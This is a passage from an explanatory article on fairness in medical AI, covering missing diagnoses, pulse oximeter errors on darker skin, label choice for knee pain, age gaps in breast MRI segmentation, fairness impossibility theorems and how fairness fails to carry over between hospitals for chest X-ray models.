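Chang and colleagues looked at MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from the same Boston hospital as the MIMIC-CXR X-rays. They compared how often patients received nine common tests in 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 admissions of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive seven of the tests, including blood cultures, chest X-rays and arterial blood gases. This difference meets the definition of disparate censorship, but it doesn't prove that Black patients were undertested, because the researchers did not compare patients at equal risk.

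A model trained on such records could make the problem worse. If it gives undertested patients low scores, and doctors consult the scores before ordering tests, those patients will get even fewer tests. The next version of the model will then learn from records with still more missing diagnoses.

Developers can try to correct the labels by estimating the missing diagnoses. The method in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) uses expectation-maximization, a standard technique for incomplete data. It replaces the automatic "healthy" label for untested patients with an estimate of how likely they are to be ill, retrains the model, and uses the new model to improve the estimates. The estimates have to come from tested patients who resemble the untested ones. But if a doctor ordered tests because of something nobody wrote down, such as how ill a patient looked, two patients with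 identical records may not be equally likely to be ill.

### An instrument that misreads darker skin

A test result can also be wrong. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines two wavelengths of light through a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Doctors use it to decide who needs extra oxygen. The reference standard is a test of blood drawn from an artery, which is slower and more painful.

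In 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan published a comparison of the two methods, using pairs of measurements taken within ten minutes of each other. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which seems safe, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients. In older data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. These are shares of apparently safe readings, so they are not false negative rates, which would be shares of the patients with low oxygen.

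Most later evidence agrees. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, covers 18 retrospective clinical studies, all but one of which found inaccuracy related to ethnicity. But two of the largest studies to take new measurements had conflicting results, and most research used race or a color chart as a rough guide to skin tone.

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin color with an instrument instead. They tested five cheap oximeters that England's National Health Service had given patients to use at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. The 903 participants were in intensive care, where staff were already taking arterial blood samples, so the researchers could compare 11,018 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings.

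At the same true oxygen level, all five devices read higher on dark skin than on light skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect on diagnosis was much larger. Patients at home were told to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or lower, the reading was above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the device. A small shift matters this much because many of the patients who need help have readings close to the threshold, where showing 95% instead of 94% means the patient gets no warning.

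Patients with darker skin also had fewer false alarms. All five devices read too low when oxygen levels were high, so a slightly higher reading could be more accurate. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the view that oximeters simply work worse on dark skin. Their participants were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers may have affected the readings, so the rates could differ in people at home. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, judged the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about how much harm the errors cause, although patients with undetected low oxygen did fairly consistently have worse outcomes.

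A clinical AI model can use oximeter readings as inputs, labels or both. If a developer trains a model to predict which patients will soon have low oxygen and takes the labels from oximeters, some Black patients with dangerously low levels will be labeled healthy. Adding more records from the same devices will repeat the error. The developer could use arterial samples instead, but only for patients who had that test. In MIMIC-IV, Black patients were also less likely to have it, so the data that could correct oximeter errors are scarcer for them.

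The most reliable fix is a better instrument, but regulators have been slow to require one. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. The FDA publishes a summary when it clears a device, and only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin color, according to an analysis reported by Sleep Review. The FDA warned the public about the problem in 2021 but missed its target of issuing new draft guidance in fiscal 2024, according to MedTech Dive.

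The FDA's draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025), is marked "Not for implementation". It recommends tests on at least 150 people with diverse skin tones, while the current international standard specifies ten people and has no requirement on skin tone. But the draft would still accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points between light and dark skin at the oxygen levels in the English study. Martin and colleagues note that this was the largest average difference they found, and that differences of this size came with large gaps in missed cases. They suggest that stricter limits may be necessary.

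Even this guidance will not bind manufacturers, and it is not yet final. In October 2026, the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency will publish second-tier documents if it has the resources.

### A better label for knee pain

Sometimes the records already contain a better label, as they did for the health-cost algorithm. Pierson and colleagues (2021) found one for osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that wears down the joint. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays, and the grade can influence who gets a knee replacement. Among patients with the same grade, Black patients report more pain than others. The cause could be something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades could miss painful damage.

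Training a model to reproduce the grades could not answer this question, because the model would also learn the radiologists' omissions. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a network to predict how much pain each patient reported in each knee, using only the X-ray. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and checked it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others.

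They then measured how much of the racial difference in pain remained among knees of equal severity. In simplified form, the calculation fits the equation

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and b is the difference that severity does not explain. If severity explained everything, b would be zero. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the racial difference in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education.

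This is strong evidence that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grades left out. An alternative explanation is that the network inferred patients' race from the X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients in general, which would shrink b even if the network detected no damage. One way to check is to test whether the predictions also separate more painful knees from less painful ones among Black patients alone. Either way, more than half of the racial difference remained unexplained, and the study did not test whether anyone would get better treatment.

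*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical analysis of the case, points out that Pierson and colleagues built their algorithm to correct a disparity that already existed in medicine, whereas researchers usually study how such software creates unequal treatment. They could do so because the Osteoarthritis Initiative had recorded patients' own reports of their pain, which gave the algorithm a better label to learn from. The improvement also depended on training the algorithm on a racially and socially diverse set of patients.

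### Errors that relabelling cannot fix

Relabelling works when the evidence for the right answer still exists somewhere, as it did for the knee X-rays and pain scores, which were both on file. If nobody collected the evidence, experts can't recover it by rereading the record.

| What went wrong | What still exists | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist overlooked a visible sign of disease | The image | Ask several readers to label it again |
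| Developers chose a poor label | Another outcome in the records | Retrain the model on that outcome |
| An oximeter read too high, but staff also took an arterial sample | The result of the sample | Use the sample as the label |
| An oximeter read too high and nobody took a sample | Other signs, such as breathing rate | Estimate the risk, or measure future patients with a better device |
| A doctor did not order a test | Symptoms, and perhaps a later diagnosis | Estimate the label, or test the patient now |
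| The patient never saw a doctor | Nothing in the medical records | Find and examine people outside the clinic |

The only way to be sure about the missing answers in the last three rows is to collect new evidence. The imaginary clinic could offer the test to a random sample of the patients it recorded as healthy. If it tested 100 from each subgroup, it would expect to find about one missed case in subgroup A and five in subgroup B. Those cases would show that the records are wrong, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size between the subgroups. To find all 30 missed patients, the clinic would have to test all 930. For some diseases the test is a blood test, but for others it is a biopsy or a scan with radiation, which doctors have good reason not to give to people who seem well.

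## Why can good, balanced data still give an unfair model?

Suppose a team trains a model on equal numbers of patients from each group, medical experts have made or corrected every label, and the model still works less well for one group. Neither recruiting more patients nor relabelling the records is an obvious fix. A study of breast cancer scans comes close to this situation.

### Outlining tumors in younger women

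The scans come from MAMA-MIA, a public collection of breast MRI scans taken from 1,506 American cancer patients before chemotherapy. *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations* (Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues, 2024) provides two outlines of each tumor. A computer program drew one, and an expert produced the other, correcting the program's outline for 1,095 of the scans. Doctors can use such outlines to measure a tumor and see whether treatment is shrinking it.

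Models tend to outline tumors less accurately in younger women. A common explanation is that younger women have denser breast tissue, which can hide a tumor's edges. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, looked for other causes. They divided the patients into three age groups (40 or under, between 40 and 55, and 55 or over). The youngest group had only 349 patients, so they used 349 from each.

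They scored each outline by how much it overlapped with the expert's, using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (voxels inside both outlines) / (voxels inside the model's outline + voxels inside the expert's)

A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel. If two outlines each contain 100 voxels and share 75, the score is 0.75. Scores range from 0 for outlines that share no voxels to 1 for identical outlines.

Parikh and colleagues first trained a model on the expert outlines, with equal numbers from each age group. They then tried three changes:

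- replacing the expert outlines in one age group with the program's, but only for tumors that the program had outlined well;
- giving every age group the same number of easy cases (143) and hard cases (206);
- training on the program's outlines throughout.

They tested each version on patients left out of its training, against the expert outlines.

| Training data (ages always balanced) | 40 and under | 40 to 55 | 55 and over | Gap, oldest minus youngest |
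|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Some of the program's outlines for the youngest | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Some of the program's outlines for the oldest | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Expert outlines, difficulty also balanced | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| The program's outlines throughout | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Better labels narrowed the gap between the youngest and oldest groups from 0.066 with the program's outlines to 0.040 with the experts'. The program had done worse on younger women, and a model trained on its outlines did too. Using the program's outlines instead of the experts' lowered the score by 0.051 for the youngest group but only 0.025 for the oldest.

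But expert labels and equal numbers still left a gap of 0.040, and balancing the easy and hard cases hardly changed it. Parikh and colleagues conclude that younger women's tumors are intrinsically harder for a model to learn, and that the kind of hard case matters, not the number.

They also conclude from the partial replacements that the gap does not depend on label quality in one age group. This conclusion is less convincing, because they replaced only outlines that were already good, and one replacement still widened the gap from 0.040 to 0.057. Scores also varied so much within each age group that the baseline gap is uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction.

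### What counted as a hard case

When Garrucho and colleagues built the collection, two experts rated the program's outlines. Parikh and colleagues classed a case as hard if either expert had rated its outline below "good". The hard cases were therefore the ones this particular program had handled badly, and a radiologist or another model may not find them difficult.

The experts also disagreed often. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.39 on a four-grade scale. It rose to 0.53 when Garrucho and colleagues merged the grades into "good" and "needs correction".

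With only two categories of difficulty, a young woman's "hard" case may be much harder than an older woman's. Equal numbers of hard cases would then still leave the groups unequal in difficulty. Parikh and colleagues believe something like this happened, but their experiment can't separate it from other explanations.

Balancing was also limited in what it could achieve, because all 349 of the youngest patients had to be in every training set. Balancing by difficulty therefore changed only which older patients the model learned from. The experiment does not show how adding another thousand young women's scans would have affected the model.

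The researchers also did not identify what makes the younger women's tumors harder to segment. These tumors were 66% larger on average, which should have raised their Dice scores, because the same error lowers the score less for a larger tumor. For example, if a model places a cube-shaped tumor one millimeter too far to the left, the score is 0.80 for a tumor 5 millimeters wide and 0.95 for one 20 millimeters wide. Two simple measures of shape did not differ significantly by age. Dense tissue and diffuse tumors without a clear edge are possible causes, but the study tested neither.

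The expert outlines could be part of the problem too. Only one expert corrected the outline on each scan, so nobody knows how closely two experts would have agreed. If experts disagree more about where a young woman's tumor ends, even an excellent model would score lower on young women.

*The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later competition, used the same 1,506 patients for training and tested tumor-outlining models from 20 teams on patients in Spain, Poland and Lithuania. Accuracy did not differ systematically by age, breast density or menopausal status. The hardest tumors to outline were small ones and those of the luminal subtype, which often have irregular edges.

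The age gap did not appear among the competition's European test patients. If young women's tumors were harder to segment everywhere, it should have. But only about 45 of the 516 patients were under 40. With so few, chance alone could move their average Dice score by about 0.06, which could easily hide a gap of 0.04. The teams could also train on other public scans, and the winner had pretrained its model on 4,799 of them. The gap may be specific to the American collection or to models trained on too little data.

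### Why one group's cases can be harder

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as more difficult for one group when even the best possible model would do worse in that group. This corresponds to the "noise" that Chen and colleagues separated from errors that data from more patients can reduce.

One difficulty is that some measurements carry less information about some patients than about others. Abdominal ultrasound images and recordings of muscle activity through the skin are often poorer in obese patients. Unequal care can have the same effect if one group is scanned with worse equipment.

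Outcomes can also be harder to predict for one group when a relevant factor wasn't measured. For example, hormone levels affect many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women than in men. If the records leave them out, women with identical records may have different outcomes more often than men with identical records. Older patients are similarly more likely to have other illnesses that complicate a prediction.

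Difficulty also affects whose records are most useful for training. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, Petersen and colleagues replaced some of the men's brain scans with the same number of women's, and the model improved slightly for both sexes. They suggest that this can happen when the signs of disease are similar in both groups but noisier in one, so the model learns more from each record in the less noisy group.

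### Does anatomy explain the sex gap in chest X-rays?

Weng and colleagues tested whether breast shadows cause the sex gap in chest X-ray models. They repeated their experiment after cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. The test is imprecise, though, because cropping also removes part of the lungs.

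In another experiment, the researchers trained models to detect pneumothorax on one archive and tested them on the other. Large sex gaps appeared only when the test images came from the NIH archive, regardless of which archive the training images came from. The cause may therefore lie in the NIH test images or their labels.

*Slicing Through Bias* traces the problem more specifically to chest drains, which doctors often insert to treat a pneumothorax and which are visible on the X-ray. The models partly relied on the drains as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label without reflecting the disease. They did worse on patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, and on those who had a drain but no pneumothorax. Once the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant, so balancing could help when it targeted the shortcut.

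More recent evidence is mixed. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one model did better on men in CheXpert, the NIH archive and PadChest, a Spanish collection. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia model that also did modestly better on men, although the test set was balanced by sex and diagnosis. One would expect a gap to recur across archives if women's X-rays were harder to read, but similar labelling errors in all of the archives could also produce it.

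*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers far more models, 117 in all. In four of five archives, no model's AUC differed significantly between the sexes. In the fifth, PadChest, AUC differed significantly for 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight detected enlarged hearts, and they did better on women.

Yet false positive rates differed significantly between the sexes in more than 100 of the 117 models, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and X-ray view. Their test for AUC usually could not detect differences smaller than about 0.035, so the models may not rank men and women equally well. But the disparity was clearest when the researchers used a single threshold to turn scores into flags.

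### Equal errors or equally reliable flags

One threshold can produce unequal errors across groups even if the data and labels are perfect. Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B are ill. The table compares two invented models.

The "equal errors" model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. The "accurate risks" model sorts X-rays into suspicious and unsuspicious, and flags the suspicious ones. In both groups, 55% of patients with a suspicious X-ray and 5% of the others are ill. Group A has 100 suspicious X-rays and group B has 300.

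| | Equal errors, group A | Equal errors, group B | Accurate risks, group A | Accurate risks, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 160 | 55 | 165 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 80 | 45 | 135 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 55% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 5% | 17% |
| Flags that are correct | 47% | 67% | 55% | 55% |

When the model's error rates are equal in both groups, 80 of 170 flags are correct in group A (47%) and 160 of 240 in group B (67%). A doctor who treats all flags alike will send too many healthy people from group A for further tests, or too few ill people from group B. To reach 67% in group A at the same sensitivity, the model would have to flag 40 healthy people there instead of 90. That would lower its false positive rate in group A to 4%, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

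When the model's risk estimates are accurate, a flag means the same thing in both groups, but the model finds 55% of the ill patients in group A and 83% of those in group B. If the only information in the X-ray is whether it looks suspicious, no model can estimate the risks better, even with data from a million more patients.

The invented numbers illustrate a general problem. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) found that even when the data represent the population correctly, the best possible model generally performs differently between groups if the groups themselves differ. Equal error rates are guaranteed only if the disease looks the same in everyone, the groups differ only in its prevalence, and the model has no information about group membership beyond what the disease itself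 reveals. Even then, the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. (Mullainathan is the economist who later argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people.) They consider three conditions that a fair risk score might meet:

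- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- ill people have the same average score in both groups;
- healthy people have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal prevalence or the score predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the prevalence in a group, y the average score of its ill members and x the average score of its healthy members. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average must equal the prevalence:

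p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

At a prevalence of 10%, x must be one ninth of 1 − y, and at 20% it must be one quarter of 1 − y. If x and y are the same in both groups, both can hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, so every healthy person scores 0 and every ill person scores 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the true risk for every combination of patient features is already known, so the conflict remains even when the developer has, in effect, unlimited data and correct labels. They also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost equal prevalence.

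Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for yes-or-no flags. It grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Critics pointed out that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for Black and White defendants. Both were right, and Chouldechova showed why with an equation:

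false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a model's flags that are correct. If an illness is more common in one group than in another and PPV is the same for both, the false positive rate and the sensitivity cannot both be equal across the groups, unless every flag is correct or the model flags no one who is ill. Outcome rates also differed between groups in the COMPAS criminal justice data, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

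Both results treat prevalence as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption and points out that the conflict disappears if people's responses to a classifier make prevalence equal across groups. In medicine, this would require something like successful prevention in the group with more disease, since choosing training records differently would not change how common the disease is in each group.

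The theorems do not establish how large the conflict must be. According to *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), many possible models nearly satisfy the main measures at once if developers tolerate differences of up to five percentage points and prevalence differs by less than 20 points. For example, a model could have a sensitivity of 80% in both invented groups, with a false positive rate of 2% in group A and 4% in group B. Its flags would be correct 82% of the time in group A and 83% in group B. Few people would object to differences that small, but this model makes far fewer mistakes than either model in the table, and someone would have to find the information that makes such accuracy possible.

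### What better measurements can change

A supporter of curation can reply that finding this information is also a matter of better data. Petersen and colleagues take this view, arguing that every cause of unequal performance can be fixed, but that developers may need different measurements as well as more patients. Medical experts would have to identify, or even invent, a measurement that resolves the uncertainty in the group with harder cases. Hospitals could then take it only for the patients who would benefit. Chen and colleagues advise developers to estimate the value of a new measurement before paying to collect it from a large sample.

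The breast cancer competition shows why this can matter more than the number of patients. In its other task, 14 teams used MRI scans from before chemotherapy to predict whether it would eliminate the cancer. They had almost 1,500 labelled patients for training, but only one team did significantly better than random guessing. Garrucho and colleagues suggest that the scans alone may not contain enough information. They cite studies that added scans taken during treatment, or laboratory analysis of the tumor, and consistently reported better predictions.

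New measurements can narrow the gap in a model's accuracy between groups, but only if they improve predictions more for the patients whom the existing data describe poorly. A blood test that works equally well for everyone may improve predictions in both groups and leave the gap unchanged. If the test works better in the group with the easier cases, the gap will grow. Pulse oximeters added useful information about almost every patient, but also added a new error for patients with darker skin.

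A more informative test may also be expensive or harmful. An MRI scan could detect some tumors that an X-ray misses, but a hospital can't offer one to every patient whose X-ray is hard to read, so the remaining gap between patient groups depends partly on the hospital's budget.

### When is an unequal result unfair?

Equal performance across groups is not enough to make a model fair. In the competition to predict the effects of chemotherapy, half of each team's score depended on having similar error rates for each group. The winning model identified only 1% of the patients whose cancer disappeared. It predicted that treatment would fail for almost everyone, so its error rates could hardly differ between groups. The team with the best predictions finished 13th because its error rates varied more.

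Petersen and colleagues call it "leveling down" when developers achieve equality by making a model worse for the group it serves best. A developer could close the age gap in the breast MRI study by making the outlines of older women's tumors less accurate, but this would not help any younger women.

Unequal performance is harder to judge because the same figures can have different causes. For example, the accurate-risks model misses 45 of the 100 ill patients in group A. This may be because group A's clinic has an old X-ray machine that doesn't show early signs of disease. The gap would then result from unequal care, and a new machine would narrow it. Alternatively, both groups may have the same machine, but group A's patients may be younger and their disease at an earlier stage, when it barely shows on an X-ray. The table would then look the same even though nobody had treated group A worse.

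The cause of the gap matters for choosing a repair, but it does not determine whether the hospital may leave the gap unrepaired. If doctors send home everyone without a flag, the 45 missed patients suffer the same harm whatever the cause. If doctors know that a normal X-ray is weak evidence in group A and order another test, the same gap may do little harm. For this reason, Pfohl and colleagues judge fairness by how a decision affects patients, not by the model itself. Chouldechova similarly calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

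Pfohl and colleagues suggest that evaluators also compare the groups after adjusting for relevant differences between them. Among patients with suspicious X-rays, 55% are ill in each group, so this comparison would show no problem with the model. That is reassuring if group A's disease is at an earlier stage. But if the old machine made group A's X-rays look unsuspicious, adjusting for how the X-rays look would hide the unequal care. Evaluators therefore have to state what they believe caused the difference before they decide what to adjust for, and they cannot determine the cause from the test results alone.

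## Does fairness carry over to another hospital?

When a team closes a gap in a model's performance between two groups, it usually checks the result on patients from the archive that supplied the training data. The next hospital to use the model may have different scanners, different patients and different reasons for ordering an X-ray. Such differences between training and use are called distribution shift. A model that relies on signs of disease should perform better under this shift than one that relies on something else in the image. Medical images contain more information about patients than radiologists can see.

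### Race in an X-ray

Radiologists can't reliably tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) found in *Reading Race* that ordinary image models can. (The Lancet Digital Health published it in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author.) The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and Emory University, using patients' self-reported race as the label. The models identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, and 0.96 to 0.98 when the researchers tested each model on the other two archives.

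They then tried to find out which features of the images revealed race.

| What the researchers tried | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Predict race from breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Predict race from the patient's recorded diseases | 0.61 at most |
| Dim the brightest parts of the X-ray, such as bone | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Divide the X-ray into nine squares and delete one | 0.90 to 0.91 |
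| Keep only one of the nine squares | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Add noise to the test images | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blur the test images | 0.64 to 0.72 |

No single feature explained how the models identified race. Body mass, breast density and disease predicted race little better than chance, and no part of the image was essential. Models could identify race even from filtered images that radiologists no longer recognized as X-rays. Scanner differences probably do not explain the result, because the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients of all races in the same places and by the same procedures. The models might combine many weak signals, but Banerjee and colleagues could not identify them.

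They also trained a model to detect disease, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to predict race. The retrained model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, although its original training used no race labels. Deleting the race column from a hospital's records doesn't remove race from the data, because the images also contain that information. The researchers could suppress it only by degrading the images too badly for a radiologist to use them for diagnosis.

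### Encoding a characteristic and using it

A model *encodes* race if someone can recover race from the numbers the model calculates for each image. It *uses* race as a shortcut if that information changes its diagnosis for patients with the same signs of disease. A model can encode race without using it, because its last layer may give the relevant numbers no weight.

Shortcuts can also involve equipment. The pneumothorax models relied on chest drains, and *Drop the shortcuts* cites evidence that models for detecting Covid-19 may use markers on the X-rays. Such a shortcut can produce a disparity even if the model has no information about the patient's sex or race.

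Suppose a model has learned that X-rays from portable machines usually show sicker patients, so it gives those X-rays higher scores. It flags 90% of ill patients X-rayed on a portable machine and 60% of those X-rayed on a fixed one. At hospital 1, half the men and half the women have portable X-rays. Hospital 2 uses its portable machine mainly on a ward for injured factory workers, most of whom are men.

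| | Hospital 1, women | Hospital 1, men | Hospital 2, women | Hospital 2, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With a portable X-ray | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Flagged from a portable X-ray | 45 | 45 | 18 | 72 |
| Flagged from a fixed X-ray | 30 | 30 | 48 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% | 66% | 84% |

At hospital 1, the shortcut affects men and women equally, so a test by sex shows no disparity. At hospital 2, the same model has an 18-point gap between men and women. Its overall sensitivity is 75% at both hospitals, so a manager who checks only that figure will conclude that the model works as well as it did at hospital 1.

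Correcting a model to make it fair at one hospital can make it unfair at another. Suppose an old scanner makes signs of disease fainter in women, and developers compensate with a training method that raises the score of anyone whose X-ray looks female. At a hospital with a better scanner, women no longer need the higher scores, and the model will flag too many healthy women.

### A test of 3,456 models

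In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how often fairness at one site carries over to others. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston archive, MIMIC-CXR, to detect fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, or "no finding". They varied the training method, the settings and the gap they wanted to reduce (by age, sex, race, or sex and race combined). They then tested the models on outside images from CheXpert, the NIH archive, PadChest in Spain, VinDr-CXR in Vietnam and SIIM, a smaller American collection for pneumothorax. The researchers repeated parts of the work with skin photographs and eye images.

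They measured each gap by the error most likely to delay treatment. For a disease, this was the false negative rate. For "no finding", it was the false positive rate, because a false positive means the model labeled an ill patient healthy.

To measure how strongly each model encoded patients' characteristics, Yang and colleagues froze the model and trained a simple classifier to predict those characteristics from its internal numbers. Models that encoded a characteristic more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation (1 would be perfect) was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. The researchers conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlations are consistent with that but don't prove it, since whatever makes a model encode age more strongly might also widen the gap in some other way.

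On new patients from the Boston archive, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the false negative rate differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Rebalancing the training data narrowed the gaps in some cases. Training methods that focus on the group with the worst results, or that penalize a model for encoding the demographic characteristic, closed the gap for enlarged hearts while keeping AUC about the same. But for "no finding", models with more equal errors across groups tended to have less equal calibration, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems.

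At the outside sites, models that had a high AUC in Boston generally still had a high one. Fairness was much less predictable. The researchers compared the gaps in Boston with the gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and characteristic:

- In eight, a smaller gap in Boston went with a smaller gap elsewhere, with a correlation of at least 0.5. The strongest was 0.98, for age and fluid around the lungs.
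- In three, the relationship was positive but weaker.
- In five, it was negative, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. For pneumothorax, with sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50.

A developer who picks the fairest model at home may therefore be picking one of the less fair ones for another hospital. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error)

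For example, a model trained at Stanford to recognize "no finding" had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Nobody could have calculated these increases from the Stanford results alone.

The researchers also tested eight rules for choosing a model without any data from the new hospital. They compared each rule's choice with the fairest model available, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and characteristic. Choosing the model that encoded the characteristic least gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The training method that did best on average penalizes encoding by training the model against a second network that predicts the patient's group.

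This guidance is useful, but the published P values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, make it look more certain than it is. Forty-two combinations are too few to produce values that small. The values appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same results, which exaggerates the certainty. CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race, so the evidence on race comes from a single pair of hospitals. Removing a characteristic is also the wrong aim when that characteristic affects the risk of disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

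### Has larger pretraining changed the picture?

Many newer systems are built on foundation models, which developers pretrain on very large, mostly unlabelled sets of data and then adapt to particular tasks. The 2026 study *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* casts doubt on the rule about encoding. The researchers adapted one such model, Rad-DINO, in several ways. The AUC for predicting race was 0.86 to 0.88 when they used its early layers and about 0.95 when they used its late layers, yet the early layers produced the largest gaps in performance. The most accurate adaptation method did not consistently narrow the gaps either.

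Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold, while the Rad-DINO study compared AUCs, which can be equal even when error rates differ. The Rad-DINO study also used only the Boston archive, so it did not test whether weak encoding helps at a new hospital. But it does show that a developer can't infer fairness from weak encoding.

Vision-language models are a type of foundation model that learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. To diagnose pneumonia, the model compares an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and chooses the closer match. Because nobody labels the training images for each disease, labelling errors might have less influence, although the model could still learn from errors in the radiologists' reports.

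Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, using five of the same X-ray collections and mainly the model CheXzero. On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero matched or outperformed radiologists at detecting several conditions, but its false negative rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The comparison by race is weak because only about 36 of the images showed Black patients, if the test images had the same mix of patients as the full archive. The gaps also appeared in much larger collections. In Boston, the rate at which CheXzero classified ill women as healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. In the Spanish archive, 45 of 48 findings had an age gap of more than 20 points.

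The most relevant comparison for other hospitals is between CheXzero and a conventional model trained on labelled images. Their AUCs for "no finding" in Boston were nearly the same (0.85 and 0.84).

| Where the researchers tested the models | Model with smaller gaps |
|---|---|
| Boston, whose images and reports CheXzero had learned from | CheXzero, consistently |
| Stanford, NIH, Spain and Vietnam | The conventional model, in general |

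Pretraining thus made the model fairer at its original hospital but mostly less fair at others. A hospital buying a foundation model would hope for the opposite, though this is only one comparison.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) compared six vision-language models, including CheXzero, in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Performance gaps were larger between age groups than by sex or race, except possibly for Asian patients, for whom there were too few cases to be sure. One model was close to guessing on most conditions. The other five detected pneumothorax better when the patients who had one also had a chest drain, so learning from radiologists' reports had evidently not removed this familiar shortcut.

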